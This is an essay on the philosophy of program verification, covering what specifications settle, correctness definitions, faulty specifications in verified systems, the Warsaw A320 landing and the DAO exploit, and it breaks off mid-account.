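Engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, but in 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that it is impossible, even in principle, to prove that a physical machine such as the till will add. He thought people were using "program" to mean both an abstract procedure, about which we can prove theorems, and something that causes a physical machine to behave in certain ways. We can learn about the second only from experience.

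Suppose a proof about the adder relies on the rule that the processor's "add" instruction returns the sum of two numbers. If the rule defines an imaginary processor, it can't be false, but the proof isn't about any real till. If the rule describes the chip in the till, it is an empirical claim that a loose connection could make false.

Ten computer scientists signed a letter protesting the article's publication and accusing Fetzer of misrepresenting their field. They replied that people who verify programs know that hardware can fail and don't claim to prove otherwise. The logician Jon Barwise treated the dispute as an example of a general issue in applied mathematics, where we can learn about the world from a theorem about a model only if the model fits the world. An engineer's calculation that a bridge will stand depends on a model in the same way, and it is still useful.

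Fetzer's main claim survives, because his critics largely concede it. One of the errors that Csmith exposed in CompCert was of the kind he had in mind. The proof was sound, but its description of the processor left out a limit. His critics are right that this is no reason to give up proofs. Engineers can also extend a proof downwards from the program to the machine code, then to the circuit diagram. The proof then depends on claims about transistors and wires, which manufacturers have tested far more often than anyone has tested the shop's program.

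Proofs and physical tests also catch different faults. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong results for certain divisions, because a table built into the chip lacked some entries. The chips matched their design, but the design itself was wrong, and trying to prove it correct could have exposed the error. A physical test can detect a bad joint in one chip, which a proof about the design can't do. For a ripple-carry adder, we could prove that the circuit as drawn adds correctly and then run the eight test patterns on each chip as it leaves the factory.

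Fetzer doubts that we can be certain a machine will follow its program, but he assumes that there is a program for it to follow. Kripke asks what makes that assumption true.

### A machine that fell from the sky

Burgess suggests that we easily overlook this question because the computers we talk about didn't fall "from the sky", in Kripke's phrase. People designed them to carry out particular procedures. To find out whether a scoring machine lacks a part, we can look up the order or ask the designer. Kripke's argument doesn't cast doubt on what we learn this way, though in his book he raises the same doubt about what the designer means by "add". For artefacts, the argument shows the standard of correctness lies outside the machine, in what people wanted from it.

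Those people may disagree. If the shopkeeper and the accountant want different things from the same till, its circuits don't determine whose intention counts. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, extends Kripke's argument to ordinary computers and concludes that, unless someone solves the problem, we may never know what computers are. That seems too strong for tills, but he also asks which user gets to stipulate what a computer computes, and what competence that user must have, and leaves both questions open.

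Suppose a machine falls from the sky, and it is a perfect duplicate of the till. We can find out how it responds to every voltage. But we can say only that it works if it is an adder, and that it lacks a comparator if it is meant to compute quus. We can't even be sure what counts as an input. As Fresco and colleagues report, Daniel Dennett pointed out that a change in temperature may be a signal or interference, depending on what the machine's designer chose. For a brain, he added, there is "no Designer to interview, no blueprint to consult".

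If someone on another planet built the machine, there may be a fact about what it is for, even if we never learn it. If it came together by chance, nothing about its origin makes either 125 or 5 the right answer for 68 and 57. There would be a right answer if a shopkeeper found the machine, printed numerals on its keys and started using it to charge customers.

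## What a formal specification settles

A shopkeeper who uses a machine to charge customers can write down what she expects of it: "For any whole numbers x and y from 0 upwards, the machine returns x + y." That sentence alone doesn't make any output a mistake, because she might be recording how a machine she found behaves rather than telling a factory what to build.

### The same formula in three roles

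Turner illustrates the difference with the greatest common divisor. A number z is the greatest common divisor of x and y if it divides both and no larger number does. A mathematician can use this formula as a definition. Someone who finds an unfamiliar program can use it as a theory of what the program computes, and a programmer can use it as a specification.

Suppose a program returns 3 for 12 and 18, whose greatest common divisor is 6. If the definition of greatest common divisor is being used as a theory of the program, the theory must be revised, but if it is being used as a specification, the program must be changed. If it is being used only as a mathematical definition, the program's output has no bearing on it. Turner compares these uses to the way one sentence can serve as an assertion, a question or a command.

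A formula can also start as a theory about one program and become the specification for another. The shop's new owner might run the old routine for a week, conclude that it adds, and copy her conclusion into an order for a replacement. She would have given up her theory if the old routine had shown 5 for 68 and 57 that week, but if the replacement shows 5, she will send it back.

Partridge and Galton (1995) complained in *The Specification of 'Specification'* that the word "specification" had no single agreed meaning that bears close scrutiny, although many practitioners and theorists assumed that it did. On Turner's usage, something is a specification because it has authority over a program. A formal specification is also written in a language with exact rules, so that people can prove, often with a computer's help, that a program meets it.

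Organisations don't always respect that authority. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) describes what happens when an organisation adopts a specification that its existing code violates. The proof fails, and the organisation either fixes the code or weakens the specification. Weakening it can be reasonable if the specification required something nobody needs. But an organisation that does so after every failed proof is using the specification as a theory of the code.

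### Correctness as agreement

The textbook *Structured Programming* (Linger, Mills and Witt, 1979) defines correctness as a correspondence between a program and its intended function, meaning a mathematical function that somebody has already stated. Linger, Mills and Witt assume a known specification and admit that they have no simple remedy when it is incomplete or keeps changing.

Their example is a loop that adds two whole numbers by moving units from y to x:

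```
while y > 0:
    x = x + 1
    y = y - 1
```

If x is 3 and y is 2, the first pass makes them 4 and 1, and the second makes them 5 and 0. Let f be the intended function, which covers only numbers from 0 upwards and replaces x with x + y and y with 0. Let p be the loop's program function. Linger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of correctness:

- **Complete correctness:** p = f. The program gives the right result wherever f is defined, and gives no result anywhere else.
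- **Sufficient correctness:** p includes f. The program gives the right result wherever f is defined, and may do anything elsewhere.

The loop is only sufficiently correct. For 3 and −2, it stops at once and leaves x at 3, although the sum is 1. This isn't an error, because f doesn't cover negative numbers. Extending f to require an error message for negative inputs, and adding a check to the program, gives complete correctness.

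Many specifications accept more than one output. Mills (1986), in *Structured Programming*, an article that shares its main title with the book, gives the example of a square root that has to be correct to eight decimal places, with any digits after that. Such a specification is a relation r, a set of acceptable pairs of input and output. Similarly, a shop that rounds its cash totals might accept anything from 123 to 127 for 68 and 57. Mills calls a program correct if

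domain(p ∩ r) = domain(r)

The set p ∩ r contains the pairs that the program produces and the specification accepts. Its domain is the set of inputs that the program gets right. The equation therefore requires the program to be right on every input that the specification covers.

### Preconditions, postconditions and loops that never stop

Another common way to write a specification divides it in two. The precondition is what the specification assumes about the inputs, and the postcondition is what it demands of the outputs. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation that joins them to a program, now usually written {P} C {Q} and called a Hoare triple. It means that if the precondition P holds when the program C starts, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q holds at the end. For the loop:

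{x = m and y = n and n ≥ 0} loop {x = m + n}

The specification needs m and n, which stand for the starting values of x and y. If the postcondition were just "result = x + y", a program could meet it by setting x, y and the result to 0.

To prove the triple, we use an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after every pass. Here it is "x + y = m + n, and y ≥ 0". It is true at the start. Each pass adds 1 to x and takes 1 from y, which leaves their sum unchanged, and a pass happens only when y is above 0, so y never becomes negative. When the loop stops, y is not above 0, so y is 0 and x is m + n. The proof covers every pair of numbers from 0 upwards, which no finite set of tests could do without further assumptions.

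Linger and colleagues prove the same thing without an invariant. They start from the claim that the loop replaces x with x + y and y with 0. If y is 0, the loop does nothing, which agrees with the claim. If y is above 0, one pass gives x + 1 and y − 1, and applying the claim to those gives (x + 1) + (y − 1), which is x + y. Mills thinks this method is harder to teach but easier to scale up to large programs, because it makes explicit how each part's function is built from the functions of smaller parts. For him, the most important practical difference is that programmers don't have to invent an invariant for every loop.

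Either proof also needs an argument that the loop stops. A Hoare triple expresses only partial correctness, meaning that any result the program returns is right. Total correctness also requires the program to finish. Our loop finishes because y starts at n and falls by 1 on each pass.

The difference matters if we change the loop's test from y > 0 to y ≠ 0. With unbounded integers, the new loop never stops for 3 and −2, because y goes to −3, −4 and so on. Yet if we drop "n ≥ 0" from the precondition, the triple for partial correctness is true of the new loop and false of the old one. Whenever the new loop stops, y is 0 and x is the sum. For 3 and −2, the old loop stops immediately and leaves x at 3 instead of 1.

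A program that loops forever on every input is partially correct with respect to any specification. No general method can decide whether a program will stop, but programmers can choose to write programs that they can prove will stop. Linger and colleagues call it a minor sin to write a program that doesn't terminate, and "a major sin to write one whose termination is undecidable".

Turner's correctness condition for the greatest common divisor has the same gap. It requires any output to be the greatest common divisor but doesn't require the program to produce an output. His program begins by dividing x by y, so given 6 and 0, it would probably fail without returning anything. It would then still meet the condition, even though the greatest common divisor of 6 and 0 is 6.

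### Three specifications for an adder

Addition can satisfy a specification that other functions also satisfy. The table gives three conditions that the shop might put in its order, all for whole numbers from 0 upwards.

| Condition on the total | Some functions that meet it | Totals for 68 and 57 |
|---|---|---|
| It is at least as large as each price | Addition; the larger price; the sum plus 1,000 | 125; 68; 1,125 |
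| The order of the prices makes no difference, and adding 0 changes nothing | Addition; the larger price; bitwise OR | 125; 68; 125 |
| It obeys the two recursion equations below | Addition only | 125 |

Even the first condition excludes quus, because 57 quus 1 is 5, which is less than 57. The second also excludes it, because 57 quus 0 is 5. But a supplier could meet the first condition with a till that charges only for the more expensive item.

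Bitwise OR compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 in each column where at least one of them has a 1. In binary, 68 is 1000100 and 57 is 0111001. No column has a 1 in both numbers, so adding them involves no carrying, and OR gives the same answer as addition, 1111101, which is 125. Kripke's example therefore can't distinguish OR from addition. Two sweets at 1p each can, since 1 OR 1 is 1, while 1 + 1 is 2. OR and taking the larger price both meet the first two conditions, so combining those conditions doesn't rule out either one. Both also give the same total however the cashier groups the goods.

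The recursion equations are:

- add(x, 0) = x
- add(x, y + 1) = add(x, y) + 1

Here "+ 1" means only "the next number", so the equations don't presuppose addition in general. To work out add(68, 57), we apply the second equation 57 times until we reach add(68, 0), which is 68, and then count up 57 steps to 125.

No other function on these numbers satisfies both equations. Any two functions that satisfy them agree when y is 0, because both return x. If they agree for some y, they also agree for y + 1, because both return the next number after the value they share. So they agree for every y. Quus breaks the second equation at 56 and 57, where it gives 5 instead of 113. That equation is the rule that one more penny of goods always adds one penny to the bill, which the shop needed in addition to Marr's rules.

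The result depends on prices being in whole pennies. If the shop also used halfpennies, the equations would allow a function that ignores any odd halfpenny in the second price. The equations also presuppose a meaning for "the next number", which is a problem about rules rather than about this specification.

A specification can also be too strong to meet. Because of overflow, no routine that returns a 32-bit integer can obey the second equation for every pair of inputs. The shop could solve this with a precondition that x + y is at most 2,147,483,647.

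### What a precondition gives away

A precondition reduces what the supplier has to deliver. Suppose the order required the sum only when both prices are below 57. A program that computes quus would then be correct, and a proof of its correctness would contain no mistake.

In the extreme case, a precondition excludes every input. Someone who wants prices between 1 and 5,000 might type the signs the wrong way round and write "x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 5,000". No number satisfies this. The triple concerns only runs that start with the precondition true, and there aren't any, so it holds for every program. A routine that always returns 5 is correct, and so is one that deletes the sales records. Mills's equation also holds for every program, because the relation r is empty and so both sides of the equation are empty whatever the program does.

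Suppose instead that the postconditions contradict each other, and the order demands that the total for every pair be both 5 and 125. No program that finishes can satisfy the corresponding triple, so a proof of total correctness will fail and somebody will notice. But a relation can represent an input with no acceptable output only by leaving that input out, so the order again produces an empty relation, and every program is correct on Mills's definition.

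A verification tool can catch the reversed signs by searching for an input that meets the precondition. This search won't catch "both prices are below 57", because plenty of inputs meet it. Only someone who knows what the shop sells can tell that the condition is too narrow.

### Testing a specification

Lahiri describes a way to test a specification before anyone has written the program. It requires some inputs with their expected outputs, and it measures two properties:

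- A specification is **sound** on these tests if it accepts every expected output.
- A specification is **complete** on these tests if it rejects the output whenever someone replaces it with a wrong one. The score is the fraction of altered outputs that it rejects.

Staats and colleagues used the same two words the other way round for oracles, so that a complete oracle passes every correct result.

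In the test where prices of 68 and 57 give a total of 125, we can replace the total with four wrong values: 124, 126, 68 and 5. The condition that the total is at least as large as each price accepts 125, so it is sound on this test. But it rejects only the 5, so its completeness score is one in four. The specification "the total is add(x, y)" rejects all four wrong values.

This method exposed a mistake in a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". GPT-4 had written the specification in Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside the code and a tool tries to prove that the two agree. The function was supposed to return the elements that two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the result to contain no duplicates. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the result should contain 2 and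 3, but the specification also accepts 2 alone or an empty list, so a program that always returned an empty list would have been provably correct.

Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed the specification by requiring that every element in both lists also appear in the result. Across the evaluation, the method found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones, all of which the human reviewers had missed.

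The scores depend on which inputs the tests use, though. If every test uses prices below 57, the specification "the total is x quus y" accepts every expected output and rejects every altered one, so it gets perfect scores for both properties. Lahiri acknowledges that a sound score on a few tests doesn't rule out mistakes on other inputs, and says the alterations should resemble errors that people and AI systems make.

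Another method alters the program instead of the outputs. *MutDafny* (2025) applies mutation testing to specifications and reports a study of 118,458 pairs of original and altered Dafny programs. If the proof still succeeds after a change to the program, the specification may be too weak. For example, if we change the shop's routine to return x + y + 1, it still meets the condition that the total is at least as large as each price. But the specification isn't always at fault, because the altered program may compute the same function or differ in a way that nobody cares about.

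### Specifications that machines write

One way to judge a machine-written specification is to check whether it catches known bugs. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of faults from large Java projects. An established tool that infers such conditions from a program's runs had missed some of these bugs.

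Three benchmarks from 2025 use specifications differently. Verina scores the model's specifications, written in the language Lean, for soundness and completeness. CLEVER is stricter and requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a hidden one that people wrote. In the vericoding benchmark, the model receives a finished specification and must write a program and a proof, so a high score is not evidence that the model can write specifications. All three depend on people having written good specifications or examples. On CLEVER, for example, a model that avoided a mistake in the hidden specification would fail the task.

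Councilman and colleagues expect even a good specification to accept some programs that the user would not. Their example is a request to create a file at a certain location. The request doesn't specify the file's contents or owner, though the user may care about both. Their system, Astrogator, takes AI-written programs that configure computers and checks them against a formal query that the user can read and confirm. On 21 tasks, it verified correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%. But if the user confirms a query without thinking about the file's owner, a verified program may still assign the wrong owner.

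### Where verified systems have failed

In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems. According to *MutDafny*, some of these faults came from incorrect or incomplete specifications.

In one case from a 2026 dispute, the specification was wrong and the code was right. The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library that includes an implementation of ML-KEM. ML-KEM, which the American standard FIPS 203 defines, lets two computers agree on a secret key. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reported two errors in the formal specification of ML-KEM that Cryspen had written for its proofs.

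One error concerned rounding. To divide by N and round to the nearest whole number, we can add half of N, divide, and drop the fraction. One function in the specification divided by 2ᵈ, where d is a setting of the method, so it should have added half of 2ᵈ. Instead it added 1,664, the right number for the function above it. When d is 1, an input of 0 should give 0, but the specification gave 832.

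The specification and the standard disagree on every input for four of the five values of d that Symbolic Software lists. Symbolic Software says the same of the fifth value, 11, but its own formulas give different results for only 640 of the 2,048 inputs. The other error was a missing conversion, which made the specification add numbers in two incompatible representations.

Since the code followed the standard, a proof that it met this specification should have failed and revealed the errors. Symbolic Software says this didn't happen because the developers had set the proof checker to accept the relevant steps without proof. It also found that the checker had by default skipped a false statement in one of the proofs, that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit.

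If the specification had been the final authority, the right fix would have been to change the code. That would have been absurd, because the changed program could not have exchanged keys with programs that follow FIPS 203. The specification governed the code, but it was also meant to describe the standard, and it did so incorrectly.

Bhargavan (2026) gave Cryspen's side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, before Symbolic Software reported these errors. He said that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and that the documentation recorded which parts of the library were unverified. Symbolic Software replied that the documentation listed proofs as complete when the checker had not checked them. The two sides also seem to count bugs differently, since none of these three errors was in code that a user would run.

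Bhargavan's experience with an older library, HACL*, suggests that faulty specifications are a real but minor source of trouble. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified supporting code, which has only 1,800 lines, compared with 245,000 in the verified source. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports a similar pattern in libcrux and a related library. Of the thirteen vulnerabilities it lists, nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, so the paper is not an independent check on the company's claims.

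The file compression program lean-zip, which AI agents wrote and verified, also had its faults outside the proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. By itself, this theorem would also be true of a "compressor" and a "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged. It covers only files that lean-zip has compressed, not files that an attacker has made by hand. The developers proved other theorems too, including some about the compression format.

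kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. An AI agent ran it more than 105 million times on unusual inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. But the part that reads a file's header had no proofs. A file of 156 bytes could claim to contain an enormous amount of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve the memory.

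The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program relies on. To reserve memory, the runtime added 24 to the requested number of bytes. If the request was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved far too little space. The proofs about lean-zip did not cover this overflow because they assumed that the runtime worked.

Verification tools can have bugs too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes that if a verifying compiler silently generates wrong code, the guarantees proved for the source code are lost. It also reports that Csmith, a generator of random C programs, helped expose fifty bugs in a tool for analysing C, and that the tool showed that some of Csmith's programs had undefined behaviour, which Csmith was supposed to avoid. The essay expresses some doubt that bugs in such tools are very dangerous in practice.

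### Moving trust from the program to the specification

If a specification can be wrong, it may be unclear what a proof achieves. Groce (2024) raises this objection in *(Programs), Proofs and Refutations (and Tests and Mutants)*, through an imaginary conversation between students about binary search. One student argues that a proof merely moves our trust from the program to its specification.

Another student answers that the specification may be much simpler. But "The total is x + y" is no simpler than `return x + y`, so the objection is fair for the shop's routine. By contrast, one equation specifies a 32-cell ripple-carry adder, and is much easier to check than the adder's circuit of well over a hundred gates. The objector replies that an operating system's specification would be far more complicated than binary search, so people would have even less reason to trust it.

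A third student suggests using a simple, slow program as the specification for a fast one. Binary search, for example, should return the same position as checking every item in order. But if the list contains the target twice, the two methods may return different positions, both of them correct. The slow program gives only one of the acceptable outputs, so the specification has to be a relation, as in Mills's definition of correctness.

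People can also criticise a specification, and Groce's students think that experts who look for counterexamples deserve more trust than any one person. Groce's own specification for binary search shows how useful such criticism can be. If the program returns a position, the target must be there, and if the program reports that it found nothing, the target must not have been in the list. Because the specification doesn't forbid changing the list, a program could write the target into the first position, return that position, and pass. The specification is short enough for a careful reader to notice this, and one more condition would fix it.

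The proof also covers only lists of up to ten items. The overflow that Bloch reported needs a list of about a billion items, so the faulty version of binary search satisfies this specification. At the end of the conversation, one of Groce's students sees that the program's author, the specification and the tests may all share an assumption about how long lists can be, and that small changes to the program won't reveal it.

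Dijkstra argued in 1977 that whether a specification suits its purpose isn't a scientific question, and that scientists should leave it to others. Groce disagrees, because mutation can produce evidence about what a specification fails to exclude, though he concedes that it can't show the specification is complete. He is right that finding such gaps can be scientific work. A tool could show, for example, that the specification of a search program allows it to overwrite the list it searches. Whether that matters depends on what the people who asked for the program want to do with the list afterwards.

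## From what people want to what gets specified

A search program that overwrites its list can meet its specification and still be useless to the person who ordered it. This error differs from a loose wire in that no part of the machine has broken. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) distinguished "errors of functioning" from "errors of conclusion". A machine makes an error of functioning if a mechanical or electrical fault makes it behave differently from how its designers planned. It can make an error of conclusion only if somebody attaches a meaning to its output. If a machine types "0 = 1" and we read this as an equation, it has made an error of conclusion, even if all its parts work.

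False output isn't always a mistake, though, as one of Turing's own examples shows. In his imitation game, a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge would soon identify a machine that got every sum right, so Turing expects its program to introduce errors deliberately. A shop might also train its cashiers on a till that sometimes shows a wrong total for them to catch. That till is working as intended if it sometimes shows 115 instead of 125 for 68 and 57.

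The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy broadens Turing's second category to cover any machine that runs its program correctly but doesn't do the task people wanted done.

### Placing a fault in the adder

In 2013 Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero expanded Turing's distinction into a classification of what they call miscomputations. They sort errors partly by the level at which they arise, from what the customer wants down to the physical run of the program. The shop's adder could have errors at any of these levels.

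| Type of error | What has gone wrong | In the adder |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The demands at some level contradict each other | The order asks for the exact sum of any two prices, but also for a total of at most four digits |
| Failure | One level doesn't do what the level above demands | The algorithm leaves out the carry, so 68 and 57 give 115 |
| Slip in syntax | The code breaks the grammar of its language | The programmer types `return a +`, and the compiler rejects it |
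| Slip in semantics | The code is grammatical but breaks another rule of the language | The routine adds both prices to a running total that it never set to 0 |
| Operational malfunction | The hardware fails | The wire for the lowest bit is stuck at 0, so 68 and 57 give 124 |

Only the last is an error of functioning in Turing's sense. The others come from people who designed or wrote something badly.

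It is less clear how to classify the error of someone who misunderstood the shopkeeper and wrote a consistent specification for the wrong thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia ties mistakes to inconsistency, which would make this error a failure. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) describes mistakes as misunderstandings between the people responsible for different levels, which would make it a mistake. The label matters less to the shop than the level, because whom to call depends on the level.

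Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that none of these is strictly an error in computing. If the programmer forgot the carry, the fault is the programmer's, and the machine carried out the instructions it had. Hardware faults are a harder case for this view. Suppose the AND gate that produces the carry in a half adder wears until it acts as an OR gate. Given inputs of 1 and 0, the circuit then outputs a carry of 1 and a sum bit of 1, which together represent 3. Dewhurst accepts that the gate may have malfunctioned but denies that it has miscomputed, since it still responds to its inputs as its present structure dictates.

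He isn't asking anybody to stop using the word, and the shop can still call 3 the wrong answer by comparing the circuit with what it ordered. The verdict can change depending on what the circuit is compared with. Dewhurst discusses a list in which Gualtiero Piccinini separates errors relative to the designer's intentions from errors relative to the blueprint. If a draughtsman had drawn the wrong symbol and the blueprint showed an OR gate, the 3 would match the blueprint but not the designer's intentions.

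Users can also use a program in ways its designers never thought of. Buda and colleagues describe a retired man, Tatsuo Horiuchi, who took up painting in 2000 and made his pictures with Excel's drawing tools. In the same year Onel de Guzman wrote the ILOVEYOU virus, which stole passwords and emailed itself to everyone in the victim's address book. Microsoft had neither planned for these uses nor explicitly excluded them. Buda and colleagues propose that an unforeseen use counts as an error only if the specification explicitly disallows it. Their definition gives the right answer about the paintings, which Excel's developers went on to promote. But it also implies that the software wasn't in error when it ran the first copies of the virus, and could be in error only after somebody had ruled such programs out.

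They also claim that a trained machine learning model has no functional specification of its own, because its function emerges from the training data. They therefore assess the data, the training process and the model together, and treat errors in the data as design errors. What people wanted still matters, however. The small network that returns 112 for 68 and 57 fits all its training examples, and we call its answer wrong only because somebody trained it to add.

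### Facts about the world

The shopkeeper ultimately wants customers to pay the right amount, and the numbers on the till's screen are only a means to that. The till can't detect the price labels or the money. In the 1990s the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how a specification for a machine relates to what people want outside it. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson 1997) describes a requirement as a condition over phenomena of the environment, and a specification as a restricted kind of requirement that a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about the environment. Zave says that the environment is the only thing that matters where requirements are concerned.

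A common way to write their scheme is

W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that what stands on the right follows from what stands on the left. For the shop, the three parts might be:

- **R, the requirement:** the customer pays the sum of the prices on the two labels.
- **W, facts about the world:** the clerk types in the price on each label, and the customer pays the amount on the screen.
- **S, the specification:** when somebody types in x and y, the screen shows x + y.

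Suppose the labels show 68 and 57. By W, the clerk types in those numbers. By S, the screen shows 125, and by W again, the customer pays 125. So R holds. We couldn't derive R from S alone, because S describes only keys and a screen.

R and S express what people want, but W has to be true whatever machine they build. If the clerk misreads a label, the till still meets its specification, but the customer pays the wrong amount. W and S also have to be consistent with each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. A team that assumed both that no customer buys two items and that every customer does could "prove" that its till meets any requirement.

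### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, ran off the end of the runway and went over an earth bank. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993* lists 70 people on board, two of whom died.

After touchdown, an airliner slows down with wheel brakes, spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift) and thrust reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forwards. Reversers are dangerous in the air. In 1991, one opened while a Lauda Air Boeing 767 was climbing, killing all 223 people on board. The A320's computer therefore kept the reversers locked until both main landing gear legs were carrying at least 6.3 tonnes. It released the spoilers under the same condition, or if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots.

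The crew at Warsaw had been warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and came in faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed. According to the *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the plane touched down so lightly that the left landing gear didn't compress enough for the computer to register a landing. As a result, the spoilers and reversers activated about 9 seconds late. An airliner landing at 70 metres a second would cover 630 metres in that time. *The A320 Accident in Warsaw* adds that the wheel brakes became effective only 13 seconds after touchdown.

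In Zave and Jackson's terms, and leaving out the spoilers, the reasoning behind the design was roughly this:

1. W: The plane is on the ground exactly when both legs are compressed.
2. S: The computer lets the reversers open exactly when both legs are compressed.
3. R: The reversers can open exactly when the plane is on the ground.

The third statement follows from the first two. At Warsaw the first was false for about 9 seconds, during which the computer did what S required but R failed. The problem lay in the designers' assumptions about landings, so neither a proof that the program met S nor any test against S could have revealed it.

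Jackson gave a simpler version in a 1995 lecture. He said the computer used the turning of the wheels to detect that the plane was on the runway, but the wheels were aquaplaning, or sliding on a film of water. In both versions, a false assumption about the world invalidates the derivation. But the official account attributes the delay to the left landing gear, which affects what needs fixing. The investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions after the windshear warning, and named the aircraft's design as one factor that had affected the crew.

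A less demanding test would have released the reversers sooner at Warsaw, but it would also have let them open more easily in the air. "On the ground" is also inexact. If one landing gear leg is compressed and the other barely touches the runway, the phrase "only on the ground" doesn't settle whether the reversers should open. The people who wanted the rule may never have considered this case.

### Asking the user

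Gaps like this are common in requests for software. Lahiri's example, a request to remove duplicates from a list, had two readings, and someone who keeps one copy of each number must also choose whether to keep the first or the last. The three resulting programs give the same output for some lists and different outputs for others.

| List | Keep the first copy | Keep the last copy | Drop every repeated number |
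|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2, 2, 5 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 4 |

Asking the user about the first list would be pointless. Her answer for the second list would distinguish the third program from the other two, and her answer for the last would distinguish all three.

TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, looks for useful questions to ask the user. A language model writes several candidate programs for a request, along with some possible tests. TiCoder shows the user these tests one by one, giving priority to those on which the candidates produce different outputs. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined". TiCoder discards candidates that fail a test she has approved, and a rejected test can also rule out candidates. In Lahiri's example, a user asks for the elements that two lists share. She rejects [2, 2] as the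 answer for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], so TiCoder drops the candidates that keep duplicates.

In a controlled study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. They also reported less mental effort, and most preferred working with TiCoder. The study was small, used benchmark problems, and measured how well people judged code, not how often the model wrote what they wanted.

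TiCoder can ask only about inputs on which its candidates differ, so it won't detect a misreading they all share. If the shopkeeper requests an adder and every candidate returns `a + b` as a 32-bit integer, they all overflow at the same point, and TiCoder won't ask about large totals.

Lahiri writes that the user's intent "exists only in the user's head", which suggests that it is already there when TiCoder prompts the user, and sometimes it is. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined being told to show some children a game, and teaching them to gamble with dice. The person who told him to do so objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. He is surely right, even if gambling never crossed his mind when he spoke. Similarly, the shopkeeper never thought about a till that shows 5 for 68 and 57, but she can truthfully say that she didn't want one.

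The user with the two lists, by contrast, may have had no intention about duplicates until TiCoder asked. If she wants the names that appear on two mailing lists so that she can write to each person once, her purpose already excludes duplicates, and she is reporting that when she says "no". But perhaps she had no use in mind that depended on it, and said "no" because the shorter list looked tidier. She might then have accepted 2 if TiCoder had shown her that first, or 2, 2 if it had come with a plausible explanation. In that case she was making a decision when she answered, not reporting one she had already made.

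The answer a client would have given if asked doesn't always show what she intended all along, because it might have depended on how the question came up. Assuming that it does also makes it too easy to blame the programmer. Suppose he delivered a program that kept duplicates before anyone raised the matter. If her reason for requesting the program already ruled out duplicates, the program was wrong when he delivered it. But if she decides only now that she doesn't want them, he made no mistake, even though the program has to change.

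The study can't distinguish these two cases, because the developers judged programs against benchmark answers that somebody else had fixed in advance. In ordinary work, a good question may improve the program by making the user decide something, even if it reveals no intention the user already had.

### Programs without a purpose

If users can leave so much undecided, we might wonder whether a program needs anyone's purpose at all. Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, asks which of two forms a program has:

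- In order to accomplish goal G, do A.
- Do A.

He prefers the second. A program that performs unrelated arithmetic on its input for no reason is still a program. People can also carry out instructions without knowing the goal. When he first taught a course that used spreadsheets, an assistant told him to put numbers in two cells and a formula in a third. He followed her instructions but did not know he was adding until she told him.

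The same instructions can also serve two goals. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, discusses an example in which two computers go through identical steps, but one plays chess and the other simulates a war. He also mentions a real method for analysing X-ray data that solves Sudoku puzzles after a few changes. If the goal were part of the program, two machines with the same text and the same steps could be running different programs. The computer scientist Robin Hill argues for including the goal anyway, since a potential user needs to know what task the program performs.

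This disagreement is largely about what to call a program. Rapaport's usage seems more convenient here because it lets us say that the shop and the games company use the same program for different jobs. As with the adder, though, somebody must have a goal before any output can count as a mistake.

Another of his stories shows when goals do matter. His wife had opened a restaurant and wrote out instructions for its morning paperwork and banking. When he tried to follow them, he found gaps, and he felt he had to know why he was doing each task in order to fill them. He thinks complete instructions would have made this unnecessary. That is plausible for the person following them, but whoever fills the gaps has to know what the instructions are for. A request to a language model is usually much less complete than his wife's list.

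### When the code and the intention conflict

People who disagree about a program usually settle the matter by changing it. This is harder once the program has moved somebody's money.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a network whose computers jointly keep a record of payments and programs. In the spring of 2016 it raised ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about 150 million dollars. Under its published terms, the code prevailed over any description of the fund that differed from it. A member could leave by moving her share to a new fund. The program transferred the share before reducing her balance to zero, and between these two steps it made a payment that let the member's own program run. On 17 June somebody used this to request the same share repeatedly before the balance was reduced. About 3.6 million ether, worth roughly 50 million dollars, left the fund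 this way.

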